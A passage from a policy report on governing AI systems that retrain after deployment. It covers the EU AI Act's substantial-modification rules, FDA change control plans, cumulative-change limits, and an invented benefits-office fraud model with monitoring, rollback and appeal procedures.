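It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the rule as applying to online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as data arrive. They contrast this with offline models, trained all at once on a fixed data set. A credit model that its provider retrains monthly falls between the two. If it does not count as continuing to learn, the explicit duty on feedback loops does not apply. The provider can still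 avoid a new conformity assessment, because Article 3(23) exempts planned changes to any system.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty in Article 15(1) to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy would still apply. A feedback loop can reduce accuracy even in a model that never updates.

Nolte and colleagues also criticize Article 15's vague terms. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which sounds stricter. They reconcile the two by treating the second phrase as an explanation of the first. But other articles allow providers to balance requirements against each other and accept some remaining risk, so they still have to decide how much resilience is enough.

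High-risk systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in a measure such as accuracy could count as consistency. By that test alone, a system in slow decline would count as more consistent than one that fluctuates more but doesn't get worse. For example, if a system's accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, from 90% in the first version to 87.8% in the twelfth, its standard deviation is 0.7 points. A system that alternates between 88% and 92% has a standard deviation of 2 points.

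The declared accuracy is a better baseline for deciding whether a retrained system needs approval again. Article 15 requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, so if a later version falls below the stated figure, its instructions are no longer correct.

In *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues more broadly that the Act's data rules are mainly designed to prevent bias before launch and offer few ways to address bias that emerges later. For example, the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm a system's performance before it goes on the market. Under a literal reading of this definition, the quality rules for testing data might not apply to the tests that a release gate runs on version 20 of a system.

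### A hiring system that retrains on recent applications

CERRE applies these rules to a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The vendor assessed it for that purpose. The retailer then also uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification.

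Because the retailer made the changes, the Act would treat it as the new provider, and the retailer would have to carry out the new conformity assessment. Under the amended Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor would have to help, for instance by supplying technical documentation and disclosing known weaknesses. The Act exempts a vendor that has clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one, but that exemption would not apply here because the system was high-risk from the start.

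Smaller changes are harder to classify.

| Change | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|
| Using the system for all of the retailer's jobs | It affects more people, but the data and functions stay the same |
| Regular retraining on the last 12 months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but performance may shift between groups |
| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change |
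| Replacing the general-purpose AI model inside the system | Accuracy may change a lot, but the first assessment may have anticipated the upgrade |

Suppose the original system shortlists 70% of qualified women and 71% of qualified men, and the retrained system shortlists 66% and 75%. If there are equal numbers of qualified women and men, the overall rate is still 70.5%, but the gap has grown from 1 percentage point to 9.

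If the plan allowed a gap of at most 3 points, the new version falls outside the plan. The retailer would then probably need a new assessment, since CERRE gives changed accuracy across subgroups as an example of something that can affect compliance. If the plan mentioned only regular retraining on recent applications, the retailer could argue that it had foreseen the change. The more precise plan therefore protects applicants better but gives the companies less freedom, and under the Act the vendor writes the first draft.

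Training data can also change while still appearing to be "data of the same kind". When the system has been in use for one month, eleven of the twelve months in its training window are from before launch. After a year, the whole window covers a period in which the system influenced whom the retailer interviewed and hired. The records have the same fields as before, but they now contain selective labels.

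Checking for such gaps may require sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus lets providers use this data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deman points out that it is hard to say when a bias has been corrected. Retraining makes this harder, because the next version can bring the bias back.

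Many pipelines test each candidate version on some real applicants before releasing it. CERRE notes that such a trial could count either as research on the new version or as use of a modified system. If it counts as use and the modification is substantial, the provider needs a new assessment before running the trial meant to show whether the version works. The Act has a separate route for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but it requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

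### An approved update that upsets other systems

CERRE's hospital example shows that an update can stay within its plan and still cause harm elsewhere. Four systems from different vendors pass results to one another. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anesthetic. System C monitors ward patients for deterioration and sets tighter alarm limits for those System A rated high-risk. System D uses System C's results to help allocate beds.

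System A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which improves its accuracy for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C validated them with System A's old scores.

Suppose System C uses tight alarm limits for patients whose estimated risk is at least 10%, and the update lowers one group's estimate from 11% to 9%. The new estimate may well be more accurate, but these patients now get looser limits. System C may miss a deterioration that it would have caught before the update, even though nobody has changed System C.

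The test for a substantial modification applies to one system at a time, so it can miss this effect. Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to collect and analyze data on how their systems perform after launch. According to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, this monitoring should cover interaction with other AI systems where relevant, and is key to managing systems that continue to learn.

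However, System A's vendor may not know that System C exists. According to CERRE, the Act barely addresses how companies in such a chain should tell each other about changes. Only the hospital can see all four systems. Before accepting an update to System A, it could run old cases through the whole chain with both the old and new versions and compare System C's alarms.

Official guidance on these questions is still incomplete. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to adopt a template for monitoring plans, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring and credit systems. The Commission's *Article 96* also requires guidelines on substantial modification but sets no date for them, and in June 2026 CERRE described them as forthcoming. IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) covers which systems are high-risk but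 not what happens when one changes.

Until the guidelines arrive, providers can use guidance from related fields. EU guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, has a similar definition of substantial modification, and draft guidance on it works through examples of software updates. CERRE recommends that the AI guidelines also list changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. It cautions that the security guidance is useful mainly for its method, since a security update and a shift in hiring rates create different risks.

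### The FDA's change control plans

US medical device law covers pre-determined changes in more detail. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that makers of learning software could describe the changes they expected and provide a protocol for making them safely. Congress wrote the approach into law in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in 2023, final guidance in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

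The guidance describes a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

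The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, so a manufacturer cannot approve its own plan, unlike a provider of hiring software in the EU. If the FDA authorizes the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol.

The plan should also state whether people or software will deploy each change, and whether every copy of the device will change the same way. The FDA therefore allows for automatic updates and for copies that adapt to local patients, but the manufacturer has to justify the tests beforehand. This requirement suits a pipeline with a release gate much better than fully continuous learning.

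Suppose a program flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans, and a radiologist checks every scan. The plan allows retraining on new scans every three months. Each version must find at least 92% of bleeds overall and 90% in every age group, and must leave at least 88% of normal scans unflagged.

| Proposed change | What happens |
|---|---|
| A retrained version finds 94% of bleeds overall and at least 91% in every age group, and leaves 89% of normal scans unflagged | The manufacturer can release it without a new submission |
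| A retrained version finds 94% overall but only 86% in patients over 80 | The manufacturer cannot release it, because it fails the plan's own test |
| The program starts clearing some scans without a radiologist | The manufacturer needs a new authorization, however accurate the program is, because its intended use has changed |

A 2026 study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that few devices use such plans and that little about them is public. A hospital may therefore know that a device can change but not know the limits on those changes. Because few devices use the plans, there is also little experience to show whether the plans keep devices safe over many updates.

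### When permitted changes add up

A plan that limits each change can still allow a large change overall. Suppose the plan lets each monthly version of a hiring system widen the gap between two groups by up to 0.5 percentage points over the previous one. After a year of permitted changes, the gap could be 6 points wider.

The total also helps identify the cause. If the gap moved by 0.5 points each month in a random direction, the changes would mostly cancel, and the typical total after 12 months would be about 1.7 points (0.5 × √12). A total of 6 points means that the gap widened every month. The probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 4,000, so a feedback loop or a steady change in the applicants would be a much more likely explanation.

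The FDA's impact assessment partly addresses accumulation, because it covers the combined effect of all planned changes. But a plan may list a single change, such as retraining on new scans, that the manufacturer then repeats 20 times. The plan also needs a limit on the total effect of those repetitions.

CERRE suggests a "backstop" for the EU, a periodic check of whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. It would otherwise leave routine updates outside the regime so that companies are not discouraged from improving their systems, and it accepts that the backstop would add to their costs. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series of papers, and companies like these would benefit from a lenient rule on routine updates, though CERRE states that its research is independent. The case for the backstop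 is still strong, because without one a provider could replace a system piece by piece and never face a second assessment.

Bank supervisors already use periodic checks of this kind. Under principles on model risk in force since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to have models revalidated regularly by people independent of the developers. In the US, 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, another bank regulator, recommended testing the original and adjusted models side by side against actual outcomes. This comparison has the weakness described earlier when a model affects its own outcomes, because the records reflect the decisions of whichever version was in use.

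Numerical thresholds can also let changes accumulate. EU rules from 2014 covered the models that banks use to calculate risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital they need. A bank needed permission for a change that lowered the risk-weighted assets under a model by 15% or more, while smaller changes required only notification. Three successive reductions of 10% would each stay below the threshold but together lower risk-weighted assets by 27%.

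The limit on total change described in the section on human oversight would also help here, if change is measured from the version that the assessor examined. In the hiring example, a total limit of 2 points would stop the process after four months. Exceeding the limit should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, because the world may have changed so that a different model is now better.

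Even a limit on the total change in accuracy can miss large changes for individuals. Suppose the assessed version and version 30 are each correct for 90% of applicants. If their mistakes affect entirely different applicants, the two versions disagree on 20% of applicants. A provider can measure this disagreement by running both versions on the same applications, without waiting for outcomes. A high rate means that the original assessment no longer describes many of the system's decisions, though the new version may be no worse.

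If each review makes the current version the new baseline, small changes can add up across reviews. Five yearly reviews that each accept a 2-point wider gap would let the gap widen by 10 points in total, so reviewers also need to compare the system with the first approved version.

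## What would a complete assessment contain?

A complete assessment of a retraining system, like the example below, has ten parts, followed by a decision on whether to use the system and how freely it may retrain:

1. the purpose and the people affected
2. every path from the output back to the training data
3. possible failures, with their likelihood, severity and speed
4. tests before launch
5. monitoring measures with thresholds
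6. the people with power to stop the system
7. limits on permitted change
8. rollback
9. appeal and redress
10. events that trigger a new assessment.

The example is a benefits office, invented along with its staff and all its figures. The office receives 10,000 claims a week. A model scores each claim for possible fraud, and staff investigate 500 of them. The supplier wants to retrain the model every week on the results of these investigations, without anyone approving the new versions. The office first ran a six-month pilot with a fixed version of the model and wrote the assessment two months later, once the last appeals were over.

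Most of the ten parts appear in at least one of three voluntary frameworks. The broadest is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which comes with online suggestions for applying it. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), is an international standard. The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, is written for police, courts, prisons and community organizations.

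### Purpose and people affected

The Council on Criminal Justice asks agencies to state the problem in measurable terms and explain why a solution without AI would not work as well. Here, about 4% of claims, or 400 a week, are fraudulent, and the office can't investigate them all. The alternative to the model is a short list of published rules, such as a rule to check claims whose stated income differs from tax records.

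Each week of the pilot, the office drew lots to decide whether the model or the rules would choose 450 claims. The office always chose the other 50 at random from all claims.

| How the office chooses the 450 claims | Frauds found per week | Innocent claimants investigated per week |
|---|---|---|
| By the model's scores | 90 | 360 |
| By the simple rules | 54 | 396 |
| By chance (calculated) | 18 | 432 |

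With the model, the office would investigate about 408 innocent people a week, or 21,000 a year, including those chosen at random. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) lists factors that make an application riskier, and several are present here: mistakes have serious consequences, many claimants are elderly or disabled, the office has far more power than they do, and they cannot opt out. The Dutch childcare case showed that an investigation can hurt a family even if it finds nothing, so this office keeps paying benefits until it reaches a decision.

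### Paths from a score back to the training data

| Path | How it distorts the data | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Only investigated claims get an outcome | 50 random investigations a week |
| Effort | Investigators search high-scoring claims harder and find more | The same checklist and time limit for all 500 |
| Judgment | A high score makes an honest mistake look like fraud | Investigators record a finding before they see the score |
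| Personal history | A past investigation raises a person's next score, even if it found nothing | The model does not receive this information |
| Timing | Simple cases close first, so the newest data contain few complicated frauds | Training waits until all of a week's cases have closed |
| Appeals | A tribunal overturns a finding, but the data still count it as fraud | Training waits for the appeal, and staff correct the label |
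| Claimants' behavior | Honest people stop claiming, and fraudsters learn what to avoid | Staff count withdrawn claims and interview some of the people |
| Other agencies | A housing office investigates people with high scores, and its findings come back as inputs | The office does not share scores |

The safeguards for timing and appeals already weaken the case for weekly retraining. Investigations take up to four weeks and claimants then have four weeks to appeal, so a label may not be final until eight weeks after the claim. A model retrained every week would still learn from claims two months old.

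### Possible failures

Tan and colleagues use ISO's definition of risk, which combines the consequence of an event with its likelihood. An assessment of a retraining system also needs to estimate how fast an error would spread, because one that spreads within days requires a different safeguard from one that takes a year.

| Failure | Likelihood | Severity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data fault sends the wrong claims to investigators | Medium | High | Hours |
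| One group's scores rise with each version because investigators find more small errors there | Medium | High | A few retraining cycles |
| The model overlooks a type of fraud, and nobody investigates it | High | Moderate | From the first version until a random investigation finds it |
| Fraudsters learn to get low scores | High | Moderate | Months |
| Eligible people stop claiming out of fear | Unknown | High | Months, with few visible signs |

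A complete assessment can list a risk as "unknown." NIST's *Measure* recommends documenting the risks that an organization will not or cannot measure and explaining why. NIST's *Map* adds that if the risks are too difficult to map, the organization may decide not to go ahead.

In the last failure, people lose money they are entitled to, and the next version also learns from fewer honest claimants like them.

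### Tests before launch

The pilot lasted six months, the minimum that the Council on Criminal Justice sets for systems with substantial risk. The Council also wants such systems validated by experts who work for neither the supplier nor the agency, so a university team repeated the analysis and checked the results for each group.

The office then simulated retraining with an injected error. It estimated the loop gain at 0.8, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 0.9, and the assessment uses 0.9. The office kept the 1,300 random claims from the pilot as the frozen reference set.

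Staff also rehearsed a failure. A manager switched the model off without warning on an ordinary working day. Within 40 minutes, investigators had a new list of claims based on the rules. NIST recommends practicing incident response in this way and timing it.

### What can 400 random investigations show?

The 50 random investigations a week are the main defense against selective labels, but they accumulate slowly. Eight weeks yield 400. With a true fraud rate of 4%, the standard error of the measured rate is

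√(0.04 × 0.96/400) = 0.0098,

or about one percentage point. The office would usually measure a rate between 2% and 6%.

That is good enough to notice a large change in overall fraud, but too coarse for comparing groups. If two groups each supply 200 of the investigations, the standard error of the difference between their fraud rates is about 2 points. The office would need a true difference of about 5.5 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the rates were 3% and 5%, the office would probably miss the difference.

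| Time | Random investigations | Expected frauds | Standard error of the fraud rate | Difference between two equal groups that the office would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 400 | 16 | 1.0 point | 5.5 points |
| 26 weeks | 1,300 | 52 | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 52 weeks | 2,600 | 104 | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |

Smaller groups are even harder to assess. A group that files a tenth of all claims would account for 40 of the 400 investigations, and one or two of those would find fraud.

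Under the supplier's plan, the office would go through eight versions in those eight weeks. Suppose each retraining adds 1 point to a false difference between two groups' predicted fraud rates, and the loop gain is 0.9. After eight retrainings, the false difference is 5.7 points, and only then does the office have a good chance of finding an error this large by comparing predictions with outcomes in the random sample. With a retraining every six months, the same error would be 1 point after the first retraining and 1.9 after the second, by which time the office would have a year of random investigations.

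The office could get its evidence faster by investigating more claims at random. But 50 random investigations find about 2 frauds, while 50 chosen by the model find up to 10, so doubling the random sample would mean finding up to 8 fewer frauds a week. Retraining less often would also reduce the number of frauds found. During the pilot, the share of model-chosen claims that were fraudulent fell from about 22% to 18%. If a fresh model always stayed at 22%, weekly retraining would find about 99 frauds a week, compared with an average of 90 for a model replaced every six months.

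The office therefore allows at most one new version every six months. It would miss about 9 more frauds a week, or 2% of all fraud, but would have 1,300 new random investigations before each release. NIST tells organizations to ask how often they should check that a system is still accurate and unbiased. It doesn't explain how to work out the answer, but a calculation like this one can provide it. The office also records that it can't reliably detect differences of less than 2 points between groups, even after a year.

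### Monitoring and the people who act on it

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the model's chosen claims that are fraudulent, over four weeks | Below 15% | Look for the cause within a week |
| The same share | Below 12%, the level of the simple rules | Switch to the rules |
| Fraud rate among random claims, over 26 weeks | Below 3% or above 5% | Check whether fraud itself has changed |
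| Error in the predicted difference between two large groups, over 26 weeks | Above 3 points | Block the next version |
| Share of a group's claims that the model selects, over four weeks | 1.5 times the office average | Examine the cases within a week |
| Fraud findings that claimants overturn on appeal, over three months | Above 10% | Stop training on new labels and review the investigations |

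The fifth measure gives the earliest warning because it doesn't require outcomes. A group that files 1,000 claims a week would normally have about 180 selected in four weeks. The alarm goes off at 270, far more than chance would produce. An alarm doesn't prove that the model is wrong, since the group may commit more fraud, but someone has to look at the cases.

The assessment gives a name, a deputy and a telephone number for each of these roles:

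- The duty manager can switch to the rules at any time and reports to the director afterwards.
- The data manager can keep any batch of records out of training.
- The release officer can refuse a new version and must sign each one that goes into use.

The release officer works outside the fraud department and has no target for recovering money. NIST says decisions on whether to proceed should be independent of financial interests. Tan and colleagues warn that accountability fails when an organization rewards staff more for a competing goal.

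### Limits on change, and rollback

The assessment permits retraining on the same kinds of data, at most once every six months. Before each release, the retrained version and the first approved version score the same 10,000 claims, and at least 270 of the 450 claims that each selects must be the same. No group's selection rate may be more than a quarter higher than under the first approved version. A new input, a different type of benefit or a larger number of investigations requires a new assessment.

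Random claims collected after launch serve as test cases for a year and then join the training data, so the model can learn about types of fraud it would never have selected.

The supply contract also limits changes to the system. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies require notice of every change, new validation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that alter the system's risks. It also recommends barring suppliers from training on an agency's data without the agency's written consent. The Council lists this clause under privacy, but it would also stop this supplier from retraining on the office's results without permission. The office consents to one training run at a time.

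The office keeps the last three versions of the model and the simple rules. If a version turns out to be faulty, the duty manager switches to the rules and the data manager removes the affected records. NIST recommends setting criteria for putting a withdrawn system back into use. The office requires that staff find the cause, the corrected version pass every release test, and the release officer sign again.

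### Appeal and redress

Restoring an old version does not help people the faulty version has already harmed. The office therefore has separate procedures for individual appeals and for faults that affect many people.

The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that people be able to challenge a decision that AI influenced, learn how the AI was used in their case, and submit new information. When an investigation starts, the claimant gets a letter that lists the documents needed and explains how to complain. Claimants learn why they were selected, even if it was at random, when they get the result. Telling them earlier would be more open, but they might tell the investigator, who is not supposed to know the reason. Someone who took no part in the investigation decides the appeal. If the claimant wins, the office pays any money owed and corrects the training label.

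If a version is faulty, the office cannot wait for appeals, because claimants don't know which version selected them. In six months, one version selects 11,700 claims and leads to about 2,340 findings of fraud. The office has to review all of these and contact the people it wronged. It can carry out 500 investigations a week, so this would take nearly five weeks of normal work, and the office needs a reserve budget for it.

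### What triggers a new assessment

| Event | Council on Criminal Justice | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|
| A year has passed | Yes, for substantial risk | The organization sets the interval |
| A new use or new users | Yes | Yes |
| A change in how the system learns | Yes | Yes, if the data or the type of system change |
| A change in performance | Yes, if it gets worse | Yes |
| A new law or policy | Yes | Yes |
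| Evidence of bias | Yes | Not listed |
| A new path from the output to the training data | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fewer than 40 random investigations a week for a month | Not listed | Not listed |
| Total change beyond the permitted limit | Not listed | Not listed |
| A plausible range for the loop gain that reaches 1 | Not listed | Not listed |

The last four events matter because of the feedback loop. A manager short of staff might cut the random investigations first, since they find the least fraud. The model's measured success would then go up, but the office would lose its only way to check the claims the model doesn't flag.

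The final draft of the ISO/IEC standard advises organizations to consider a new assessment when a system's data change, and to complete it before making the change. Read literally, this would mean considering one before every weekly retraining. The Council on Criminal Justice calls for a full assessment when an update changes the system's "learning processes, or decision logic". A retrained model has new decision logic even if the learning process is the same, so it is unclear whether routine retraining counts. The office avoids the question by assessing a range of changes in advance and starting a new assessment when a version falls outside that range.

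### The decision

| Option | Expected frauds found per week, including the random investigations | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy: weekly retraining without approval | Up to 101 | The next version arrives before there is enough evidence about the last |
| Retraining every six months with human release | About 92 | It needs staff time and a steady supply of random investigations |
| A fixed model | 101 at first, then falling | It would do no better than the rules after about 15 months, if the decline continues |
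| No model, only the simple rules | 56 | The office finds less fraud and investigates more innocent people |

The office rejects full autonomy because the only advantage is catching about 9 more frauds a week, and even that depends on the new versions staying accurate while they learn from the cases they select.

The choice between the model and the rules is closer. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends careful implementation when a system's risk and opportunity are both substantial, and generally avoiding a system with substantial risk and little opportunity. The model finds 36 more frauds a week than the rules, a substantial improvement. But the Council also gives less weight to gains that go to the organization while individuals bear the risks. Claimants gain much less, because the model leads to investigations of 360 innocent people a week, only 36 fewer than the rules.

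The office decides to use the model, with a new version at most every six months and a person approving each release. The first retrained version replaces the pilot's model at launch if it passes the tests. Using the model requires both the random investigations and an independent release officer. If the office can't pay for both, it should use the rules instead, because they don't learn from their own results and anyone can read them.

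A fixed model would be simpler, and the office may return to that option. The decline from 22% to 18% during the pilot could partly be chance. After a year, the office will compare the latest version with the first one on the same random sample of claims. If the first version still does about as well, the office will have little reason to keep retraining.

### What the three frameworks leave out

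The standard's section headings are a rough guide to its contents, and the table below uses them for most of the ISO/IEC column.

| Part of the assessment | NIST | ISO/IEC | Council on Criminal Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paths back to the training data | A reminder to consider feedback loops | No heading | No |
| Failures | Likelihood and severity | Failures and misuse | Consequences of errors |
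| Tests before launch | Yes | No separate heading | Independent validation and a pilot |
| Monitoring | Limits, and actions when a system exceeds them | Monitoring and review | Yes, including results by group |
| Power to stop | Yes | An approval process | Yes |
| Limits on change | A decision on each new version | Assessment before a change | A right to refuse updates |
| Rollback | Backup systems and criteria for return | No heading | Yes |
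| Appeal | Yes, with appeal rates as a measure | No heading | Yes |
| Triggers for reassessment | Regular reviews | A list | A list |

NIST comes closest to dealing with feedback loops. It tells staff to consider the risks of feedback loops and spreading errors if a system behaves differently in use than it did in tests. This comes too late for loops that leave accuracy looking normal, and the guidance includes no method for tracing a loop or estimating its strength. NIST also recommends regular updates with "more representative data" to keep differences between groups within limits. That is sound advice for an office with a random sample, but without one, an update could widen the differences.

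NIST's overview of problems with monitoring deployed systems lists insufficient research on feedback loops between people and AI. The agency is revising its AI Risk Management Framework, partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST does not give feedback loops as a reason for the revision.

The ISO/IEC standard has headings for data quality, model development and a system's operating environment, but none for retraining or feedback loops. An organization could describe its loops under any of these headings, or omit them and still fill in every section. The final draft does advise organizations with interconnected AI systems to consider assessing them together. If the benefits office did this, its assessment could cover its exchange of data with the housing office.

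The Council on Criminal Justice's framework has the most practical safeguards of the three and distinguishes fixed systems from adaptive ones. For complex systems with substantial risk, it recommends regular revalidation and the ability to freeze deployment. But it never mentions feedback loops or selective labels. It defines model drift as a change in performance "due to shifts in data patterns", without noting that the system may have caused the shift. An agency could complete every form in the framework and still not discover that its patrols, arrests or bail decisions determine what the next version learns.
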